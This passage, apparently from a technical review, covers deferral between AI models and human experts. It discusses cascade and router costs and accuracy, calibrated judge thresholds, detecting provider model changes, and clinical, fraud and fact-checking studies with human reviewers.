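| Router: Sol 80%, Astra 20% | 12.60 |
| Cascade: Sol first, 20% deferred to Astra | 14.00 |

Using the predictor's answer to decide whether to defer costs an extra 7 cents per 1,000 questions when the predictor is Luna and an extra $1.40 when it is Sol. With Sol, a cascade that defers more than 80% of questions costs more than sending every question to Astra.

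Repeated sampling can make a cheaper model cost as much as Astra. Five answers from Luna cost 1.75 dollars per 1,000 questions, but five from Sol cost 35 dollars, the same as one answer from Astra. A single answer from Sol would also cost as much as one from Astra if Sol wrote 3,300 tokens, including any reasoning billed as output, and Astra wrote 500.

To use these prices in the system loss, the company has to assign a dollar cost to an error. If a wrong answer costs 1 dollar, a 3.5-cent call to Astra adds a fee of 0.035, and deferring is worthwhile when Astra is at least 3.5 percentage points more likely to be right than the predictor. The fee is higher for long questions, so under a fixed budget the rule should rank questions by gain per dollar instead of gain alone. For example, spending 10 cents on one long question with a gain of 0.30 prevents 0.3 errors on average, while spending it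 on ten short questions with a gain of 0.10 each prevents one. Bouchard proves a version of this for cascades with several models, where the best thresholds make the expected accuracy gained per unit of cost the same at every step.

Using Sol for everything is also a better baseline than the predictor alone. According to the table, a Luna–Astra cascade with 20% deferral costs about as much, so it is worth building only if it is more accurate than Sol.

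### Cascades against the best single model

Bouchard made this comparison with eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five benchmarks. At each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half of the questions to pick the best cascade and the other half to test it, over 50 random splits. The baseline was the best single model within the same budget.

Two-model cascades gained between 2.1 and 8.2 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark and the deferral score. The table gives the gains for four of the nine scores. Mean negentropy measures how concentrated the token probabilities are and requires no training. The Diff-01 rules estimate the next model's gain over the current one.

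| Benchmark | Mean negentropy, untrained | Embeddings, trained on the current model's correctness | Diff-01 on token probabilities | Diff-01 on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 3.93 | 2.33 | 3.89 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 6.62 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.79 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.01 | 4.65 | 6.48 | 7.32 |

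Averaged over the benchmarks, the untrained score gains 5.5 points and each Diff-01 rule gains 5.6. So when token probabilities are available, a learned rule has no general advantage over a plain threshold, as on ordinary image data.

The result is more encouraging for developers whose API returns only text. The embedding rules need no token probabilities, and the one with the Diff-01 target did as well on average as the rules that use them. A rule trained on the same embeddings to predict only whether the current model was right gained 4.1 points on average. The two rules also used different kinds of regression, but the different targets are the more likely explanation for the gap, because the Diff-01 rule can also learn where the expert will fail.

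Part of these gains can be achieved without a deferral rule. Suppose Sol is 70% accurate, Astra is 80% accurate, and the budget is 21 dollars per 1,000 questions. The best affordable single model is Sol, which leaves 14 dollars unspent. Sending a random half of the questions to Astra uses the whole budget and raises accuracy to 75%. A cascade's measured gain over the best single model therefore includes 5 points that random routing would also provide.

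To isolate the value of the score, Bouchard derives an identity for the gain over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates. With one predictor and one expert it is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\big(A_1-\tfrac12\big)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\big(A_2-\tfrac12\big)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the accuracies of the predictor and the expert. $A_1$ is the AUROC of the predictor's score for its own correctness, and $A_2$ is the AUROC of the same score for the expert's correctness. With accuracies of 70% and 85%, $A_1=0.8$ and $A_2=0.7$, the gain is $0.063-0.0255$, or about 3.8 percentage points. If the score predicted the expert's errors as well as the predictor's, with $A_2=0.8$, the gain would fall to 2.5 points. When the score mostly detects questions that are hard for both, the expert receives many questions that it also gets wrong.

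In cascades of up to three models on MATH, a simulated first-stage score with an AUROC of 0.9 did 3.9 points better than random deferral when it reflected only the current model's correctness. A score with the same AUROC that mostly reflected difficulty shared across models did 1.1 points worse than random. Published AUROCs for a model's confidence are therefore weak evidence of how well a cascade will work unless the same score is also tested against the expert's answers.

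Allowing three, four or five models instead of two raised average accuracy in only 17 of 135 comparisons, by at most 0.43 points. FrugalGPT had tuned both the choice of models and the thresholds, but its experiments used three-model cascades and did not compare them with the best pair.

Deferring more can also lower accuracy, even with a sensible score. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a cascade that starts with its strongest model and passes on the least confident cases. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the system deferred 20–30% of cases. For another type, deferring at any rate lowered accuracy, so using one threshold for all types would have wasted calls on some types.

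### Routers and the single well-chosen model

A router has to predict from the question alone which model will succeed. RouteLLM, an influential early example that Ong, Almahairi and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses between two models. It learns from pairwise comparisons, which show which of two answers people preferred. These comparisons are plentiful, but the answer people did not prefer may still be correct.

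Li and colleagues tested ten routing methods on the same 33 models and 21 datasets. One part of this benchmark uses 20 small models with about 7 billion parameters each. Shihab and colleagues report its average scores.

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC | 61.3 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| GraphRouter | 70.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2 |
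| MODEL-SAT | 71.9 |
| Avengers | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Oracle for each question | 91.6 |

The best routers beat the single model by 3.9 points, and one router did much worse. Choosing a model using only the dataset a question came from would gain 5.1 points, so the routers may be doing little more than telling mathematics questions from programming questions. Avengers, one of the two best routers, groups similar questions and trains no neural network. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, it picked one of them only 24.6% of the time.

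For this reason, the benchmark is also less useful to a company whose customers ask a narrow range of questions. If they ask only about billing, a router has no such mixture of subjects to exploit, and the best single model may be even harder to beat.

The other part of the benchmark uses 13 flagship models of late 2025, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. The best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4% relative to GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers, including FrugalGPT, did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the result does not isolate the quality of its routing.

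A nearest-neighbour router is much simpler than the learned routers and does about as well. It finds the past questions most similar to the new one and uses the model that did best on them. In *The Routing Plateau*, it came within 0.35 points of the best of 21 routers on all five benchmarks. When all the routers had ten times as much training data, it matched the 69.4% average of eight learned routers that also had fine-tuned text encoders.

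Randomness in the models' answers explains little of the large gap in accuracy between the routers and the oracle. *The Routing Plateau* took ten answers to each question from each model and labelled a model correct if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of the gap remained.

Most routers learn separate parameters for each model in their pool and need retraining when the pool changes. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* proposes a router that can use models released after its training.

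1. Sort a large set of unlabelled questions into groups by similarity.
2. Run each new model on a small set of labelled questions and record its error rate in every group.
3. For a new question, find its group and choose the model with the lowest error rate plus a penalty proportional to its price.

Adding a model requires only the second step. On a benchmark with 112 models, a third of which were not used to train the router, this method performed nearly as well as a router trained on all of them. It works less well when a model's error rate varies widely within a group of questions, because the router treats every question in the group alike.

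In a harder test, routers built from Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, were applied to academic benchmark questions. The nearest-neighbour method had an area under the deferral curve of 0.472, worse than the 0.507 from mixing models at random. The grouping method reached 0.529. It did best, at 0.545, when it sorted questions by seven yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the question requires several steps of reasoning. Only this version matched the most accurate single model, at 97% of that model's cost. Routing between models may therefore save very little when users' questions differ from the training set.

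### Judges with a guaranteed rate of agreement

Thresholds usually come with no promise about accuracy. Jung and colleagues provide one for language-model judges. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and a tolerated chance of failure, $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration cases, the chosen threshold $\lambda$ satisfies

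$$\Pr\big(\text{judge agrees with people}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The method takes a few hundred comparisons with human verdicts and starts from a very high threshold. It counts the disagreements among the cases above the threshold and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. While this limit is at or below $\alpha$, it lowers the threshold and repeats the test. Suppose 100 cases lie above the threshold and both tolerances are 10%. The threshold passes with five disagreements, which give an upper limit of about 9%, but fails with six, which put the limit slightly above 10%. A developer who looked only at the observed rate would accept nearly twice as many disagreements.

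In a cascade, each judge has its own confidence threshold. A case goes from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4 until one judge's confidence meets its threshold. If none does, the system gives no verdict. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, as the theory predicts. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 met the target in only 42% of splits.

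To meet the guarantee, the cascade judged only 55.7% of the summaries, and people would have to judge the rest. People also tend to disagree more on the cases that the system leaves unjudged. On chatbot conversations, annotators agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on those cases and 90.2% of the time on the cases it judged.

Jung and colleagues report a saving of up to 40%, but this is relative to calling GPT-4 the same number of times. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. For a target of 80%, just above the 77.8% that GPT-4 reached alone, a cascade judged 77.6% of cases for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost.

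*Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses a different guarantee, for cascades that answer questions directly. At each step it builds a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and it defers if the set holds more than one candidate. This guarantee holds on average over all questions, so the error rate among the accepted answers can be higher. If the sets miss the right answer 5% of the time and the predictor keeps half of the questions, up to 10% of its accepted answers could be wrong. A company that promises customers a certain accuracy needs the conditional guarantee that Jung and colleagues provide.

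Both kinds of guarantee assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The agreement target still held more than 90% of the time.

### What access to the weights adds

A developer who can change the small model could train it to be less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, do this with a loss called Gatekeeper. For one training case it is

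$$\alpha\cdot\mathbf 1\{\hat y=y\}\cdot(-\log p_y)+(1-\alpha)\cdot\mathbf 1\{\hat y\neq y\}\cdot\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's current answer, $p$ its probabilities, and $u$ the uniform distribution over classes. The weight $\alpha$ is unrelated to the tolerance above. The loss makes the model more confident when its answer is correct and moves its probabilities towards $u$ when it is wrong. The model does not learn the right answer to the cases it gets wrong, because the expert will handle those. For text, the loss applies to each token.

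Rabanser and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the expert, on science questions, general knowledge and school mathematics. They measured what share of the possible improvement over random deferral the system achieved. Tuning raised this share by a factor of about 7 on the easy version of the ARC science questions and about 10 on the hard version. Two methods that need no access to the weights gave no meaningful improvement: telling the model to be less confident when unsure, and letting it answer "N" for "not sure".

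The factors overstate the benefit, because tuning with a small $\alpha$ also made the small model less accurate. The measure compares each model with its own random-deferral line, which starts lower for a weaker model. In an invented example, the expert is 80% accurate and always right when the small model is. Before tuning, the small model is 70% accurate and achieves 10% of the possible improvement over random deferral. After tuning, it is 60% accurate and achieves 70%. The measure rises sevenfold, but the system's accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates, falls from 75.4% to 74.2%. A developer should therefore check the system's accuracy at the intended deferral rate before choosing $\alpha$.

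The experiment also lacks a trained deferral rule for the untuned model. A Diff-01 rule on embeddings might recover some of the benefit of tuning without changing the weights, so it remains uncertain how much performance is lost with black-box access. Tuning is also less practical because a developer has to repeat it for every new version of the small model, whereas a separate rule needs only new answers.

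### When the provider changes the model

A provider can change a model behind an API overnight, whereas an image classifier that a hospital has bought stays the same until the hospital installs an update. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, where the provider keeps the model but changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure, from *product drift*, where the provider replaces or removes the model. The model's name may not reveal either kind of drift. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a default snapshot with no date in its name.

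Such changes are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those monitored. Almost all involved models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be stable. Two of the providers contacted declined to share details, so some of the changes remain unconfirmed. Infrastructure faults can matter as much as new weights. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests.

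A change in the predictor can shift its confidence scores, and the old threshold will then defer too many cases or too few. This shows up in the deferral rate, which is easy to monitor. A change in the expert is harder to notice, because the predictor's scores and the deferral rate stay the same even though deferring may no longer improve the results.

Several tests can detect a change in a model through its API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters are still the same, and aims to use few enough tokens for regular monitoring. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points to a method that can tell 42 model versions apart with eight questions and over 95% accuracy. This method helps detect when one version has replaced another, but it is less suited to detecting small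 changes within a version.

A detected change may not affect the deferral rule, so the developer next measures accuracy by rerunning both models on a fixed set of labelled questions. At the prices above, 500 questions cost about 18 dollars for Luna and Astra together. Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If 5% of a model's answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is at most about 1 percentage point, compared with about 2 for two separate samples of 500 from a model that is 85% accurate. Some answers switch even when the model has not changed, so the developer should first run the set twice on the same model to see how many.

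If the scores still rank cases well after a model changes, a new threshold is enough. If one model has improved on some subjects and got worse on others, the rule needs retraining on new answers from both models. A router that works by groups instead needs new error rates for each group of questions. The existing labels stay valid, so these updates require no new human labelling. The guarantee from Jung and colleagues no longer holds once a judge changes, because the calibration describes the old judge's confidence. Running the new judge on the same human-labelled comparisons and repeating the threshold test restores the guarantee.

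*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that companies test each update before adopting it, as they would with any other software. They can do this only if the provider announces the update and keeps the old version available during testing. If the provider changes the model without notice, they can test it only after their customers have received answers from it.

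## Studies in which the expert is a person

In most of the experiments so far, the experts were other networks. Studies with human experts use three designs. *Replay* applies a deferral rule to past cases and looks up what the clinician or analyst decided at the time. Live experiments ask people to judge cases that a model has deferred. Clinical studies change how a hospital works and follow the patients. Clinical studies give the strongest evidence and replay the weakest, but researchers have tested learned deferral rules mostly by replay.

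### CoDoC: a rule that uses only the model's score

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral rule for diagnostic models that a hospital cannot change. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. For each training case, CoDoC needs the model's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It does not use the medical image.

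The model calls a case positive when its score $z$ is at least some threshold $\theta$. Deferring a positive case changes the result only if the clinician would call it negative. That corrects a false alarm if the patient is healthy, and misses the disease if the patient is ill. Below the threshold, deferring matters only if the clinician would call the case positive. Put a weight $\lambda$ on sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system identifies) and $1-\lambda$ on specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The advantage of deferring is then

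$$A(z)=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda)\,f(z,M=0\mid Y=0)-\lambda\,f(z,M=0\mid Y=1) & \text{if } z\ge\theta\\[4pt] \lambda\,f(z,M=1\mid Y=1)-(1-\lambda)\,f(z,M=1\mid Y=0) & \text{if } z<\theta\end{cases}$$

Here $Y$ is the true diagnosis and $M$ is the clinician's opinion, with 1 meaning disease. The term $f(z,M=0\mid Y=0)$ measures how common it is for a healthy patient to have score $z$ and be cleared by the clinician. CoDoC defers when $A(z)$ is positive. This rule compares the expert with the predictor in the usual way, using only the score $z$ as input and a separate weight for each kind of error.

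These densities are hard to estimate from few cases. One of the tuning sets contained only 26 cancers, so many different pairs of cut-offs give identical results on the tuning data. CoDoC smooths the densities by replacing each case with a small bump and adding the bumps up, which gives $A(z)$ definite crossing points. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing worked better than a direct search for cut-offs when tuning sets were small, but made almost no difference when they were large.

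The UK test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. UK screening normally uses two readers, with a third opinion if needed. Each cell in the middle three columns gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

| Test set and reader of deferred cases | Clinicians alone | Model alone | With CoDoC | Human reads per case with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
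| UK, one reader, tuned for specificity | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 | 0.15 |
| UK, one reader, tuned for sensitivity | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 | 0.34 |
| UK, double reading, tuned for specificity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 | 0.7 |
| US, population new to the model | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 | About 0.5 |
| US, a different developer's model | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 | 0.47 |

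For double reading, Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. The workload figure matches the fall from 2.1 reads per case to 0.7. The specificities imply a smaller drop in false positives of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%.

They also describe the version with one reader, who reads only 15% of the scans, as more accurate than double reading, but the table does not support this. Specificity is 0.4 points higher and sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, so the system would avoid roughly 100 false alarms but miss about 13 more cancers. Few screening programmes would call that an improvement. In their statistical tests, sensitivity counts as "non-inferior" if it falls by less than 5 points, which is about 21 cancers in this test set.

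The 96.7% sensitivity in the last row is based on only 30 cancers, 29 of which were detected, so the evidence for higher specificity is much stronger than the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same.

CoDoC still performed well under some changes that often make medical models less accurate. The model alone did worse on a US population that was new to it than it had in the UK, but a deferral rule tuned on local cases still improved on both the model and the radiologists. For readers whose opinions had not been used to tune the rule, sensitivity rose by an average of 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9. CoDoC also deferred more scans of women over 70, for whom the model was less reliable, although it had no information about age. For this group, it recovered much of the model's lost specificity but did not outperform the human reader.

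The same paper includes a negative result from Dhaka, where 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis, and three radiologists and five commercial models judged the X-rays. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the models but required one human read for every three or four patients. It gave no significant gain for the two best models. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral regions and trained the rule on the test set itself, but it still gained almost nothing. A hospital can run this check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system, but the check covers only rules that use the score, not rules that also use the X-ray.

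Smaller medical studies have found similar results. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a model gave confident answers about pneumonia for more than half of its test cases. A group of radiologists diagnosed the rest together, and the combination was more accurate than either the model or the radiologists alone. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a decision model for staging liver fibrosis cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis.

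### Several analysts with limited time

CoDoC treats the clinic as a single expert. A fraud department has several analysts, each with limited hours, and usually only one reviews each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system designed for this situation. It comes from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

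DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates the chance of fraud. A second model uses the case and the analyst's identity to estimate the chance that this analyst will be right. Because one model covers the whole team, it can learn habits that analysts share from everyone's records, and it needs only one analyst's answer per case. A solver then takes a batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, and looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, given how many cases each analyst can review. Only the solver uses these limits, so a change in the rota does not require retraining. When some errors matter more than others, training gives them more weight.

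Assigning a whole batch at once matters because the best analyst for one case may be more useful on another. In an invented example, analysts A and B can each review one case. A is right with probability 0.97 on the first case and 0.95 on the second, while B is right with probability 0.90 on the first and 0.60 on the second. A system that works through the cases in order gives the first to A and the second to B, for an expected 1.57 correct decisions, whereas the opposite assignment gives 1.85.

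The nine analysts in the test were simulated. Alves and colleagues say that no large public dataset with several human answers was available and that making one would be expensive. *FiFAR (2023)*, another Feedzai dataset, also supplies synthetic answers and capacity limits. The simulated analysts are more realistic than an expert who knows five classes perfectly and guesses the rest, because their errors depend on many features of a bank account application, but they do not get tired or learn.

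The table gives the cost of errors per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1. One-versus-all, the main competing method, trains a separate model for each analyst and assigns an alert to the next best analyst when the first choice has no capacity left.

| False-positive rate of the alert system | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
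| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4%, which roughly matches the gap between DeCCaF and one-versus-all. They attribute the reduction to the shared model of the team. However, DeCCaF also assigns cases in batches and one-versus-all does not, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributes. In the first row, DeCCaF is barely better than assigning alerts at random, and the estimates of which analyst would be right ranked cases no better than chance.

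The experiment also provides little evidence about when to defer. The researchers gave the classifier and each analyst about a tenth of the alerts, so roughly 90% went to people regardless of the scores. They mainly tested how to divide work among the analysts.

Each analyst had answered about 2,900 randomly assigned alerts. In practice, assignments are rarely random. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that fraud analysts usually review only the purchases about which the model is unsure, perhaps 5% of the total, so there is no record of how they would do on the other 95%. Filling in the missing answers with a model of the expert may not help, because it assumes that the answered cases resemble the unanswered ones. A company could instead send its analysts a small random sample of purchases. Alves and colleagues also suggest random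 assignments because a system that sends the hardest cases to the best analyst will make that analyst's record look worse, which is unfair if the company uses the record to judge performance.

### Why replay can mislead

Replay assumes that people would have given the same answer if the case had reached them through a deferral system. A radiologist who is used to reading a full day's scans, most of them easy, would see mostly difficult ones after deferral, perhaps with a note that the model's confidence was low. The radiologist might then read more carefully, or might tire and recall too many patients.

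In the earlier hospital example, the rule sent 200 of 1,000 scans to radiologists. According to the records, they had misread 10 of these, and the system was 95% accurate. If they misread 20 when they received only these scans, accuracy would drop to 94%, the same as if they read all 1,000, though they would still read only 200.

Records can also lack the true outcome. Leitão and colleagues give the example of a declined purchase, which can never be found fraudulent because it never takes place. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. An analyst who declined every purchase would have no recorded mistakes, and a deferral rule trained on those records would send that analyst as many cases as possible. Fraud among accepted purchases is still discovered, so the records contain some information. If two analysts receive similar cases and decline the same share, the one who lets less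 fraud through is better.

Medicine has a milder version of the problem, since doctors take biopsies mainly from patients whose scans look suspicious. The UK data for CoDoC include 39 months of follow-up for all the women, which catches many of the cancers that the first readers missed. A hospital that tuned a rule on last month's scans would not have that follow-up yet.

### People who know that the model has deferred

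Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption that people's answers stay the same. The task was to decide whether a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera contained an animal. A fixed group of models scored each image, and a rule with two cut-offs deferred about 1% of the images. On the recorded labels, individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate and the models 97.2%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have given 99.4%, so deferral looked promising.

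The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. For some images, they also told participants that the model had deferred, showed them its prediction, or did both. The table shows how often participants were right. The two approximate figures are derived from averages in the paper.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
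|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | About 59% |

Telling participants about the deferral helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants inferred the image was hard and concentrated more, but the study did not record response times. Showing participants the prediction hurt, because they followed it more when it was wrong. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others.

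If these two figures stayed constant, showing the prediction would help overall only when the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred images. In the full test set it was right on 57.7%, so hiding the prediction would still have been better. A good deferral rule makes hiding more likely to be the better choice, because it defers the cases where the model is unreliable.

The accuracies are far below the 96.1% in the recorded labels, but the gap does not measure the error in replay, because the deferred images were much harder than average and the participants were different people. The experiment shows that the wording on the screen can change accuracy by several points, an effect that cannot be learned from recorded labels. With only 1% of images deferred, the effect on the whole system is tiny. At a deferral rate of 30%, a change of 3.5 points in the expert's accuracy would change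 the system's by about one point.

Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for every task. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the effects combined somewhat differently. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) ran a related experiment in which a model delegated images to people. According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming (2025)*, delegation improved both performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew about it. This is compatible with the wildlife result, since telling people about delegation can change how much it helps even if it helps either way.

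### Human raters for the output of language models

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied deferral in fact-checking. Companies use both human raters and other models to check whether their language models' statements are accurate. The Google DeepMind team built a model that searches the web and labels a sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The model answered 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed with the majority. The team sent sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less to people.

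| Who rates the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with unsure cases to people | 89.3% |
| Model, with unsure cases to people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

This is plain confidence thresholding with a human expert, and it worked even though people were less accurate overall. On the 280 deferred sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the 89.3% figure is slightly optimistic, though a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the model alone. The result without assistance is also a kind of replay, because the raters had judged all 1,918 sentences and the researchers afterwards used their answers for the 280.

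The kind of help raters received mattered more than the decision to defer. Showing them the model's search results and selected quotations raised the system's accuracy by another 2 points. If the same 280 sentences went to people, the raters must have been right on about 85% of them. When raters also saw the model's reasoning, label or confidence, they relied on the model too much. As in the wildlife experiment, people benefited from information about the case and did worse when shown an unreliable answer.

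As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best way to combine people and models changes over time. In a two-stage system, the estimates of $q(x)$ go out of date when raters become more accurate, even if the predictor stays the same.

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), found much less benefit. Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting deception, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual errors. Majority answers from three people were 62.5% accurate, and Anthropic's Sonnet was 65.3% accurate. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so an oracle that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%.

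Real rules achieved almost none of that improvement. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing. For each they tested up to three rules: use whichever answer has the higher confidence, use the human answer when the model's confidence is low, or predict from both confidences which answer is right. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Only the second rule could have saved any human work, because the other two need the person's answer first.

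Weak confidence signals are part of the explanation. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Another likely cause is that people struggled with the same items. When Sonnet was wrong, the majority of raters was right only 36.7% of the time, so finding one of Sonnet's errors usually did not lead to a correct answer.

Differences in design also help explain why fact-checking gave a better result. Jain and colleagues studied a single task, used 50 model answers per sentence and chose a threshold for that task. Shi and colleagues used at most five answers for their confidence signals, fitted each rule to several datasets together, and tested it on new items, including two kinds of task absent from training. Their test is closer to how an organisation would use one rule for many jobs, but a rule trained separately for each task, with enough human answers, might still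 do better.

Here too, people with assistance were less accurate on the items the model got wrong. Their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. In a second method, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although people became more accurate overall. For deferral, that loss matters more than the overall gain, because the system needs the expert most where the model fails. People were not randomly assigned to the groups with and without assistance, so some of the difference may have other causes.

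### Mammography in everyday use

Two studies of breast screening took place in working clinics. PRAIM is a German observational study from 2025, and MASAI is a randomised trial in Sweden with results up to 2026. In both, a fixed commercial model scores each mammogram, and set thresholds on the score affect how radiologists read it. In MASAI, the score determines whether one or two radiologists read the scan. In PRAIM, the software labels some scans as normal and shows a warning if a radiologist clears a scan it rates as highly suspicious.

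Both studies test triage with a fixed model, not a learned deferral rule. Neither sets its thresholds by comparing the model's errors with the radiologists' errors, and people still read the mammograms. CoDoC, by contrast, would leave about two-thirds of the UK scans unread by any clinician. Dvijotham and Cemgil state that their research used only historical data and did not take place in clinics.

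The clinical studies avoid the main weakness of replay, since the radiologists knew about the model and made real decisions. MASAI also assigned women to the two kinds of screening at random, so differences in cancer detection are unlikely to come from differences between the women. In PRAIM the radiologists chose when to use the software, which makes the comparison less certain. But in both studies the radiologists could see the model's output, which was also used to arrange their work. The results therefore combine the effects of triage and assistance, and replay experiments give no indication of how to separate them. A trial of a learned rule would need to compare it with a simple threshold on the same model and show radiologists the same information in both groups.

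### Measuring the effect of deferral in a running system

A hospital that already uses a deferral rule can learn about the rule's effect from its own records, without a trial. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) treat deferral like a medical treatment and estimate how much it changes the chance of a correct answer. The method depends on which answers the hospital can obtain.

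If it can run the predictor on the deferred cases, it has both answers for each of them. The average effect of deferring is then just the difference in accuracy:

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M=Y\}-\mathbf{1}\{h(X)=Y\}\mid r(X)=1\big]$$

Multiplying $\tau$ by the deferral rate gives the system's gain in accuracy over the predictor alone. Palomba and colleagues found a $\tau$ of 20.9 points on a set of chest X-rays with a deferral rate of about 20%, so the whole system gained about 4 points. A hospital can use the system's gain to work out how many errors it avoids, and $\tau$ to judge whether each consultation is worth its fee.

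Palomba and colleagues also calculated the effect separately for men and women. It was 26.2 points for men, but smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero for women. Their conclusion that deferral helped male patients but not female ones goes too far, because a small sample can fail to detect a real benefit. The result is still a good reason for a hospital to check such groups separately.

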